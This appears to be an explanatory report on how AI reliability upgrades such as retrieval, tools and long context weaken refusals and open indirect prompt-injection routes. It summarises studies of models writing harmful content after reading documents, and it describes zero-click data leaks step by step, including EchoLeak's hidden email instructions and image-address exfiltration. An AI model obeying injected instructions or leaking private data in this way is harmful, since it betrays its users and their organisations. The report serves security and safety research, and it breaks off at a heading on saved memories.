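# When Reliability Improvements Create New Misuse Pathways in AI Systems

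## What a reliability upgrade is and how it can help misuse

A reliability upgrade is a change intended to make an AI system's answers or actions more accurate, current or dependable. Some of these changes have also made the systems easier to misuse. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, warned in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that even "positive, innocuous-seeming improvements to LLMs" (large language models, the programs behind chatbots) can sometimes have unforeseen consequences. Anthropic was referring to longer inputs, which let users paste in hundreds of examples of bad behavior for a model to imitate, as Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed in the research paper of the same name.

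The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines reliability as consistent performance of a system's intended function under the conditions its designers had in view. It uses a separate term, robustness, for safe behavior in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to use the system to cause harm. A more reliable system is not necessarily safer, because a developer can raise reliability and lower robustness with a single change. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the drop in robustness, because nobody in the test is trying to cause harm.

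### How a model learns to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it gets, harmful or not. Developers then add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as further training on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model learns to associate certain features of a request with refusal and applies those associations to new requests. Some of these features have nothing to do with harm, and Xue and colleagues say they cause overrefusal, in which a model declines innocent requests. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process because the request contains the word "kill".

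A model can also answer a dangerous request that it should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. The model answered the request worded like a dry engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the composition.

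For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method that grades the reply instead of the request. Each reply in training gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 receives no reward, however helpful it is, but a refusal that points the user to safe alternatives can still receive a fair amount. Under either method, the model learns caution from particular kinds of input, so an upgrade that changes the input may put the model in conditions it wasn't trained on.

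### What retrieval, code execution and longer inputs add

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023) describes two limits of a bare language model. The model knows only its training data, which goes out of date, and it can only produce text. To get past these limits, OpenAI released a web browser, a code interpreter and a document-retrieval tool together.

Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching documents or web pages and placing them in the model's input before it answers. A search program finds the passages closest to the user's question, and the model answers using those passages, the question and an instruction. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) says RAG is popular because it can reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), brings in recent information without retraining, and lets the system attribute its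 answers to sources.

With code execution, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the result goes back to the model. A correct program avoids the mistakes a model can make when it multiplies two long numbers by predicting digits. OpenAI found that early users liked the tool for mathematics, data analysis and converting files. OpenAI ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to files and networks, and blocked internet access. The company conceded that this made the tool less useful.

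The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, compares it to working memory. According to Anthropic, a window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models took 1 million or more, enough for several long novels. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, also takes 1 million. A user can now provide an entire contract or a large body of code instead of choosing extracts. However, accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so adding text does not always improve the answers.

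In 2023, OpenAI warned that plugins could risk "increasing the capabilities of bad actors", and its testers found that without safeguards the plugins could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI was less worried about the retrieval tool. It reasoned that the tool had no external effects, so the main risk was data authorization and privacy. It did not list weaker refusals as a risk, but An and colleagues measured that effect two years later.

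### The vocabulary of attack and defense

Imagine a restaurant with a chatbot whose training taught it to keep the house sauce recipe secret.

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model answer a request it learned to refuse. For example, a diner might ask the chatbot for a play in which the chef reads the recipe aloud. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a pancake blog might include an instruction to recommend one brand of syrup, written in white letters on a white background. When a diner asks the chatbot to summarize the blog, it then advertises that syrup.

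The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates these attacks by what the attacker controls. A jailbreaker is the system's main user and sends it queries, while someone using indirect injection controls a document or page that the system will read. How much either attack matters depends on what the system can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that words that are harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous once the model has permission to change a database.

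A guardrail classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. In the restaurant example, it would read every reply and block any that listed the sauce's ingredients. Because it is separate, it can still catch a harmful answer when the chat model fails to refuse, provided it classifies the answer as harmful.

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it cause harm. The restaurant might pay a friend to spend a week trying to get the recipe out of the chatbot before it goes live. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that produce a harmful result under a stated scoring rule. If the friend tries 100 times and gets the recipe 7 times, the rate is 7%.

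The scoring rule can change a system's reported success rate even when the system stays the same. Suppose a single attempt works 10% of the time. A tester who allows four independent attempts at each request, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, more than three times the single-attempt rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements.

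Uplift is how much more a person can do with a system's help than without it. If a home cook gets a sauce right in two tries out of ten with a cookbook and six out of ten with a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is four more successes per ten tries. A high attack success rate does not guarantee much uplift. If a restaurant's recipe is already on its website, a chatbot that reveals it every time has an attack success rate of 100% but provides almost no uplift.

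### Three routes from an upgrade to misuse

A reliability upgrade can help misuse by weakening refusals, by opening a channel for outsiders, or by making the system's help more valuable to someone who can already get it.

One way an upgrade can help misuse is by weakening refusals, so that the new system answers a harmful question the old one declined. This takes no extra skill from the user and no jailbreak, although an upgrade can also make jailbreaks easier to write.

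Outsiders can influence a system more directly once it reads things its user did not write. If a model sees only what the user types, an outsider has to persuade the user to paste something in. Once the model fetches web pages by itself, anyone who can publish a page has a chance of getting words into its input. The user may be innocent and is quite likely to be the victim. Some definitions of misuse exclude such cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reserves the word for cases in which the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm. That definition is useful for sorting defenses, but it would hide one of the main risks of retrieval, so in this report, misuse also includes harm that an outsider intends.

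When an upgrade makes a model's help more valuable to misusers, the change is harder to detect because the model may refuse just as often as before. Suppose a swindler can already get a chatbot to write code for a fake online shop, but half of the code fails to run. After an upgrade, nearly all of it runs. If the attack success rate measures only whether the model complied, it can stay at 7% even though each success does more damage than before.

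Accidents, in which nobody intends harm, are separate from misuse. Shah and colleagues call them mistakes and give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Accidents matter here mainly because reliability upgrades are supposed to reduce them, and Shah and colleagues list better AI capabilities among the remedies. A single upgrade can therefore make accidents rarer and misuse easier. A developer who counts all harmful outputs together could see the total fall without noticing that the share from deliberate misuse had grown.

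### Risk offset and the matched comparison

A risk offset is an increase in misuse risk that an upgrade causes and that cancels some or all of the upgrade's benefit. An upgrade with an offset may still be well worth having. For example, if an upgrade stops a hospital chatbot from inventing drug doses but causes it to occasionally answer questions it should refuse, its overall value depends on how often each error happens and how much harm it does.

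A risk offset is similar to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. A risk offset instead compares the upgraded system with the same system without the upgrade. If a rival's product already gives criminals the same help, an upgrade can have a large risk offset but hardly any marginal risk.

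The "causes" part of the definition is difficult to establish because developers seldom change one thing at a time. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training, so any of these could explain a difference in their unsafe answers. Yuan and colleagues therefore built a second pair of models that differed only in the type of safety training. They tested both pairs on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies per prompt. The results were broadly similar for the two pairs, but only the controlled comparison can show that the new safety training was responsible.

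Evidence that a reliability upgrade helps misuse should come from a matched comparison, in which the same model gets the same requests with the upgrade on and off. An and colleagues ran this comparison for retrieval. They gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, once with no documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used the same classifier to judge all the answers. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them. Since the model and the questions stayed the same, the retrieval set-up is the most likely cause of the increase.

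However, the prompts with documents also told the model to answer only from those documents, so the experiment tested retrieval together with its usual instruction. A different instruction, which also allowed the model to use its own knowledge, gave nearly the same result, so the exact wording is less likely to be the cause. The experiment also tested models rather than finished products. An and colleagues used their classifier, Llama Guard 2, only to grade the answers, but a company that ran it as a filter would have blocked the answers that make up the 9.2%.

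*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) breaks the comparison down further. It tests models on each harmful question with no documents, with random harmless documents, with documents on the topic that lack the answer, and with a set that includes the answer. The random documents, such as articles on arboretums or on birds and climate change, control for length. They produced the safest behavior in all five models, which suggests that length alone does not weaken refusals. However, a model may decline only because it cannot find the answer in the documents, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that researchers should not count this as unwillingness to help.

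The right measurement for a matched comparison depends on the route by which the upgrade helps misuse. Counting unsafe answers with the upgrade on and off is enough to detect weaker refusals. When an upgrade opens a channel for outsiders, their text never reaches the model with the upgrade off, so the success rate with it off is close to zero and the rate with it on is nearly the whole increase. When an upgrade makes the model's help more valuable, measuring the effect requires an uplift study in which similar people attempt the same task with the old version and with the new one, since the number of refusals could be identical for both.

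## Retrieval that lowers refusals without any attacker

An and colleagues found that most of the models they tested refused fewer harmful requests when given harmless documents to read. The experiment tested whether models would keep refusing, as one would expect, since harmless documents might even make a model safer by giving it respectable text to base its answers on. The user asked a harmful question without a jailbreak, and no outsider supplied hidden instructions, so nobody attacked the system in the usual sense.

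### Safe documents, unsafe answers

Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with documents than without. An and colleagues sorted their 5,592 questions into 16 risk categories, such as malware, fraud and adult content. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of these categories without documents and in all 16 with them, and its overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

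One possible cause is unsafe content in Wikipedia itself, which describes some famous computer viruses in detail. To check, An and colleagues had two models judge whether any of the five paragraphs for a question contained an unsafe answer to it. They counted a set as unsafe only when both models judged it unsafe, and then corrected false alarms by hand. They found that 94.7% of the sets were safe.

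Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time after reading a safe set and 31.5% of the time after an unsafe one. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of set came up gives the overall figure:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe documents therefore led to 7.5 of the 9.2 points, or about four fifths of the unsafe answers. A company that removed every dangerous page from its collection would still get most of them. An unsafe set was four times as likely as a safe one to produce an unsafe answer, but such sets were rare. If safe documents had left the model at its original 0.3%, the total would have been about 2%.

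An and colleagues report the same breakdown for the other models. These five show the range:

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

One question was a request for a guide to escaping the police in a high-speed chase. Llama-3-8B refused when it had no documents, but wrote the guide after it was given paragraphs about the history of car chases, a fugitive bank robber and the best cruising speed for a Spitfire. Most of the tips came from the model's own knowledge, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents. It took one tip from the documents and got it backwards, recommending GPS trackers as a way to get away when police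 use them to follow fleeing cars. It also advised the driver to consider surrendering. The guide would be of little use to a fugitive, but the experiment still counted it as unsafe because it measured whether models answered, not how much the answers would help someone do harm.

An and colleagues suspect that refusal training does not carry over to the new task. The training discourages a model from answering harmful questions directly, but in a retrieval system the model's task is to summarize sources, and a relevant source may make the topic look acceptable. Once the model starts to answer, it tries to be helpful by adding its own knowledge. A single document could change a model's behavior significantly, and more documents tended to make the behavior worse. Most of the automated jailbreaks that An and colleagues had built for the model without retrieval failed when retrieval was added,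 but users don't need a jailbreak when the model answers a harmful question asked directly.

### Why Gemma only looked safe

Retrieval hardly affected three of the models: Zephyr, Gemma-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zephyr was not very cautious to begin with, since it gave unsafe answers 38.5% of the time without any documents.

Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, does well in the table, but it is poor at using the documents it is given. An and colleagues gave every model 445 harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma refused 22.2% of them, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs had nothing relevant, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. Gemma also got only 42.5% right, while the rest scored at least 63.6%. A model that can't find the answer to a harmless question will also fail to find material for a harmful one, which lowers its count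 of unsafe answers. If Google had made Gemma better at reading documents, its rate of unsafe answers might well have gone up.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.8% of the harmless questions correctly, the best result of the eleven models, and refused 3.8%. Its overall rate of unsafe answers with documents was still only about 1%. Low risk at the start does not explain this, because Llama-3-8B also started low, at 0.3%. Close reliance on the documents does not explain it either. When An and colleagues supplied random paragraphs instead of relevant ones, Claude rarely answered from memory, but Llama-3-8B did so even less. The remaining possible explanation is that Claude's refusal training carried over better to inputs with documents. The experiment can't confirm that, but it does show that a model can use retrieval well with very little loss of safety.

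All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages describe old systems.

### From Wikipedia to the open web

Yu and Papakyriakopoulos (2025), in *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, reported that refusals fell as developers widened a model's access from no outside sources to Wikipedia, a fairly tame collection, and then to the open web. They named this effect "safety devolution". Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, expanded the work to four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

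Retrieval made the answers more reliable. On questions about Wikipedia topics, the score of Meta's Llama 3.2 rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. But refusals fell at the same time. On one set of harmful requests, the five models refused 97% on average without retrieval, 80% with Wikipedia and 78% with web search. On another set, the averages were 84%, 63% and 61%. Switching from Wikipedia to web search lowered the averages by only about two points, and some models refused slightly more with web search. These figures are much better evidence that retrieval weakens refusals than that a less controlled source weakens them further.

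Yu and Papakyriakopoulos also wrote that models with web access performed comparably to uncensored ones, which are copies modified to remove refusals. Some of the later results on biased requests fit that claim, but it is too strong for harmful requests. In the expanded study, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of the first set of harmful requests in its normal state, 55% with web search, and 6% once uncensored.

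Yu and colleagues also varied the number of documents retrieved and the search method. One document caused most of the drop in safety, as it had for An and colleagues, and retrieving more added little. A better search method roughly tripled the share of relevant documents retrieved, but it did not lower safety further and often raised it slightly. So the drop in this experiment came from having retrieval at all, and a developer who already had it could improve the search without making it worse. Telling the model to consider ethics and safety before searching and answering raised refusals, but usually not to their original level.

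Yu and colleagues let the model decide whether to search and what to search for. This is realistic, but it means the query, the choice of page, the page's content and the extra instructions all changed together.

### Pages that warn against the act

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated these factors by choosing the pages in advance. They matched 320 harmful requests from a standard test set with 1,405 real web pages, then gave the requests to eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters under four conditions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

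| Condition | What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Pasted page | The text of a page, followed by the request | 2.47 |
| Fetch on request | A web address and the request together; the model opened the page and then answered | 2.66 |
| Fetch first | An instruction to open the page, and the harmful request only afterward | 2.44 |

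The attack success rate, counting scores of 3 or more as successes, was 28.7% without a page and 47.1% when the model fetched one on request. A score of 3 is a low bar because it covers answers that engage with the request and give no warning but contain nothing glaringly inappropriate.

The effect of retrieval also varied by subject, which the averages don't show. A quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text, which the models often supplied from memory. The models scored 3.14 on these requests without a retrieved page, which left little room for retrieval to make the answers worse. On cybercrime requests, the mean score rose by 1.50 points with retrieval.

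Nawal and colleagues graded each page by its attitude to the request, from arguing or warning against the act to explaining how to do it. Pages that explained how to do it led to the most harmful responses, with a mean score of 2.91. But pages that opposed the act still raised the mean to 2.25, from 1.80 without any page. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote one after reading a fire-safety site's advice on how to evacuate a building and record the details of a threat.

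The effect vanished when the page had nothing to do with the request. The mean fell to 1.72, slightly below the level with no page, even though the unrelated pages covered unsavory topics (malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux). A page weakened the models' refusals only when it was about the crime in the request. This agrees with the finding in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that random documents produced the safest behavior.

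A test by Nawal and colleagues mostly rules out one explanation for the low score, that a model told to answer "based on the content" of an irrelevant page may simply report that the page doesn't help. They had six models fetch the Wikipedia article on bicycles and then asked the harmful question without mentioning the page. The mean score was still only about 1.7.

### Why refusals weaken

Nawal and colleagues propose two mechanisms, topical activation and commitment bias. In topical activation, a page on a subject brings out related knowledge the model already has, whether the page promotes the subject or warns against it. In two Qwen models, 88% to 90% of the three-word sequences in the newly harmful answers did not appear on the warning page, so the models were not copying from it. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the dangerous terms on warning pages with neutral placeholders but kept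 the warnings, most of the tendency to refuse came back.

Commitment bias makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has fetched a page for it. The evidence comes from comparing fetching on request with fetching first. The model uses the same tool and reads the same page in both, but fetching first lowered the mean from 2.66 to 2.44. Part of that improvement could come from the extra turn of conversation, which gives the model a fresh chance to refuse. To test this, Nawal and colleagues added a harmless greeting before the usual combined request, which produced only about a third of the improvement.

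Fetching first is an easy fix when the user supplies a link, because the system can open the link before it passes on the question. In seven models, it also raised accuracy on trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%. It doesn't work for open-ended search, where a model has to see the request before it can write a query. It also leaves most of the problem in place, because pasting the page into the prompt, with no tool, accounts for 0.67 of the 0.86-point rise.

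Systems that fetch pages themselves may also refuse fewer harmful requests because of how their tools are described. A model needs a description of each tool it uses, which developers usually write in a structured format full of brackets and labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% when the same requests came with an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. They also measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for the chatbot and 0.74 for the agent. Padding the chatbot's input to the same length barely changed its score, so length did not explain the drop. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text raised the agent's score to 0.89.

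Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate the tool-use format with taking action. This may explain part of the drop in refusals that Yu and colleagues saw in their agents. It can't explain the results of An and colleagues, whose models received documents but no tools. It also can't fully explain the results of Nawal and colleagues, because the models that fetched irrelevant pages had the same tool description and kept refusing.

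Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, studied models that take both pictures and text. A typical request included a picture of a pickpocket at work and asked how to do the same. The tools could zoom in on the picture, label the objects in it, read its text or run code on it. Refusals fell even though none of the tools brought in an outside document. The researchers also tested a fake zoom that returned the original picture. Models failed to refuse 34.0% of the time with one version of the zoom and 34.2% with the other, so the researchers concluded that calling the tool matters more than what it returns.

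This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that irrelevant pages are harmless, because the fake zoom returned the same picture of a pickpocket, which was still about the harmful request. The experiment shows that a tool can have this effect without supplying anything new. Whether an unrelated picture would have the same effect remains unknown from this experiment.

Takehi and colleagues think the harmful request gets lost as tool results pile up. In support, they found that repeating the request and the picture just before the final answer cut the failure rate by 7.6%. Failures were also more common after more tool calls, even among requests the model had refused without tools. This second result is weaker evidence, because a model that is going to refuse probably makes few tool calls, while one that is going to help may make several.

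### Newer and larger models

The effect is much smaller in most commercial models. Nawal and colleagues gave six of them pages that opposed the harmful act. Scores rose by 0.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. The average rise for the eight open models was 0.45.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis, because Nawal and colleagues left out requests for copyrighted text. They reasoned that the opposing pages on copyright are not properly on topic, since they discuss enforcement and not the work the user wanted. That is a fair reason, but the pages lowered the scores on those requests by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the six models, and the positive averages for these four depend heavily on the exclusion. Fetching first also made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful.

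A model can also refuse before it fetches anything, in which case retrieval can't weaken its refusal. The main experiment gave models a web address and told them to open it first. Nawal and colleagues also ran a version that left out the address, told the models to consult the web and made the tool optional. In that version, Qwen2.5-3B tried to fetch a page for 85.1% of the harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%.

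More recent models have the same problem. Takehi and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the rate of failing to refuse rose for every one when it had tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. A version of Gemini 3 Flash with Google's own built-in image tools failed to refuse 48.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the plain version. The study tested image tools, not retrieval, so it shows that current models still lose some caution when they use tools but does not update the figures for documents.

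The most recent evidence on web pages comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which tested ten models with pages that directly assist a harmful act. Translating only the page made no consistent difference, but requiring the answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%, at least in four commercial models. Most of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi. Answering in the language of the source sounds like a sensible feature, but a developer who tested it only in English would miss this increase in harmful answers.

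### Whether the scoring could create the result

Nearly all of these numbers depend on one model grading another, and they could be misleading if the grader makes more mistakes when documents are present. That could easily happen, because a flat refusal is simple to grade, but a summary of documents about a harmful subject may look dangerous when it isn't. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) points out that an answer without a refusal can still be harmless, for instance if it is incomplete or technically wrong. Random grading errors would not matter much, since they would affect answers with and without documents alike.

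This could affect the results of An and colleagues the most. Their grader, Llama Guard 2, saw only the question and the answer. It disagreed with a second grader 15% of the time, which is more than Llama-3-8B's nine-point rise. When Nawal and colleagues tried the next version, Llama Guard 3, as an output filter, its false alarm rate rose from 7–9% without a fetched page to 21–25% with one. If Llama Guard 2 has the same bias, part of Llama-3-8B's rise is grading error, though the guide to car chases shows that some of the rise is real.

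Filtering answers with Llama Guard 3 still cut the attack success rate after a fetch from 46.4% to 5.1%, compared with 3.6% for filtered answers without a page. Screening the pages themselves worked badly, because the filter flagged only 39.4% of even the most helpful ones.

Nawal and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4o, more thoroughly. Two people rescored 400 answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them, and found no bias in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored about 800 and agreed with GPT-4o on 92.1% of them about whether the answer was harmful, with the disagreements split almost evenly, 33 one way and 32 the other. Errors like these could hardly explain a rise from 28.7% to 47.1%, but they could explain a rise of 0.07 points on a five-point scale, so the smallest effects in commercial models are much less certain. The 2.3-point rise in GPT-5.4 is also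 much less certain, because Takehi and colleagues compared their grader with people on only 100 answers, and the two disagreed on 3% of them.

Nawal and colleagues ran one test without a grader at the final step. For 50 requests on which a warning page had made Qwen2.5-7B more harmful, they measured the probability that the model would begin its reply with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry". It was 83% with no page, 18% with the warning page and 77% with an unrelated page. The size of the drop is not typical, because these requests had already shown the effect, but its direction matches the graded scores.

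The language study also recorded how often models called the tool to fetch the page, which can be counted without a grader. The ten models fetched it 46.9% of the time when harmful requests were in English and 67.4% of the time when the requests were translated into six other languages. These rates reflect the decision to fetch, not the effect of reading the page, but they confirm that refusals can weaken for reasons unrelated to scoring.

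Grading can also err in the other direction, as it did with Gemma, by counting a model's failure at a harmful task as a refusal. Nawal and colleagues checked for this in their four smallest models by having another model sort 200 Chinese or Hindi answers that the grader had marked as harmless. It classed only 40.0% as real refusals. In 51.5%, the model being tested had either blamed the language or produced nothing usable. No person checked this sorting, but a separate comprehension test is consistent with it. The small models could state the aim of 99.2% of the harmful requests in English, but only between 10.0% and 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Better training in those languages would make the models more reliable for the people who speak them. It would also remove failures that are now graded as harmless, so the number of harmful answers could rise even if the models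 refused as often as before.

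## Retrieved text that carries an outsider's instructions

Unlike the people who wrote the fire-safety advice in that experiment, someone who uses indirect prompt injection intends to influence a language model. They hide instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the model will read.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A model in a retrieval system receives the developer's instructions, the fetched documents and the user's question as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are also tokens, and the model has to learn to follow them. Whether a sentence is a command also depends on the situation. "Please send the latest budget to the auditors" is data when the user wants a summary of the morning's mail, but an instruction when the user tells the assistant to deal with whatever has come in.

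Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language has no fixed structure that a program could check in the same way.

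Kai Greshake and colleagues first described the problem in full in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). As Reddy and Gujral recount, Greshake's team showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules. Later assistants can reach far more than web pages.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, and gives the relevant passages to a language model. Ravia (2025) says in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that this makes the answers more relevant and better grounded in the company's documents.

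Only employees can put questions to Copilot. However, almost anyone can send an employee an email, which then sits in the mailbox that Copilot searches. In January 2025, Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security found that this was enough to steal data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711. The data moved in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions. The employee did not have to open it.
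2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and the search returned the email together with internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its input and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program tried to display the image, and its request for that address carried the information to the attacker's server.

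Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", because the victim only has to use the product normally.

The attacker could not know what the employee would ask, so the email covered many workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave, to match as many questions as possible. Ravia reports that the email was retrieved for questions on various topics.

Microsoft had several safeguards, and all of them failed. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. Copilot also normally names its sources, but the email contained an instruction not to mention the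 email.

The link filter and the list of approved sites had ordinary bugs that Microsoft could fix. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because colleagues and clients constantly send each other requests for information, and a classifier strict enough to catch every disguised instruction would probably block a lot of real mail. Ravia calls detecting emails with such instructions "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)".

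Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published its findings in June. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. These options make retrieval less useful, since Copilot can't tell an employee what a supplier offered last week if it can't use outside mail.

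Microsoft (2025) has since described a layered defense. It marks untrusted text so the model can recognize it, runs a detector, asks for the user's consent to some actions, and blocks known leak routes with fixed rules. The fixed rules do not depend on the model's judgment, because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model writes.

Reddy and Gujral slightly overstate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that attackers could use to take data from a working product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in the same Copilot product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, it began with an email and took data from the inbox, but it required the victim to click a link in Copilot's answer, which EchoLeak did not. Researchers carried out both attacks, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used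 EchoLeak against its customers.

### What a leak needs

Data theft of this kind needs three things in one session: private data the model can read, content from someone the user has no reason to trust, and a way to send information out. Without access to private data, there is nothing to steal. If the model reads only its user's own files, it receives no instructions from outsiders, and if it has no way to send information out, it can't send an outsider any secrets it finds.

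A feature that developers added for reading the web can also send data out, which is easy to overlook. Copilot could not send email by itself when Aim Security attacked it, but a program also transmits data whenever it requests a page or an image. The request includes the address of the page or image, and that address can contain a password as easily as a file name.

The same three parts recur in leaks that researchers have found since 2024:

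| Leak | Outsider's text | How the data left | What the victim did | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Copilot leak | Email | Link in the answer | Clicked the link | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, through a Teams service | Asked a question | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Visit to a web page | Ran research on the inbox | August 2025 |
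| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Prompt inside a link | Visit to a web page | Clicked the link | August 2026 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, saved file or code | Asked a question | September to November 2026 |

An email assistant has all three parts by design. The way out is difficult to remove, even though users would seem to miss it least, since they want the assistant to read private files and mail from strangers. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) shows why by reporting three new zero-click leaks from the same research team, which now belongs to Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how they worked. In one, Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the stolen data. In another, Copilot saved a document with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's own background software later followed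 the link. The third used Copilot's ability to run code.

Faisal observes that each new ability had created another way for data to leak. The image leak closely resembled EchoLeak, but used Bing instead of Teams. Bing was already on the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had closed the route that the researchers reported, but another service on the list could be used in much the same way.

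The three-part condition covers only data theft. If a model cannot send data out, an outsider whose instructions reach it can still make it give the user a false summary or bad advice, or delete a file if the model has permission to.

No source reports a victim of any of these leaks, so they show what an attacker could have done but are little evidence of how often it happens. Some would also have been hard to notice. In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the data came from OpenAI's servers, so *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the victim's browser and company security software might have no record of it. The companies that found the flaws sell protection against them, so they have a reason to stress the danger, although Microsoft did confirm and fix the Copilot flaws.

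### The August 2026 flaw and saved memories

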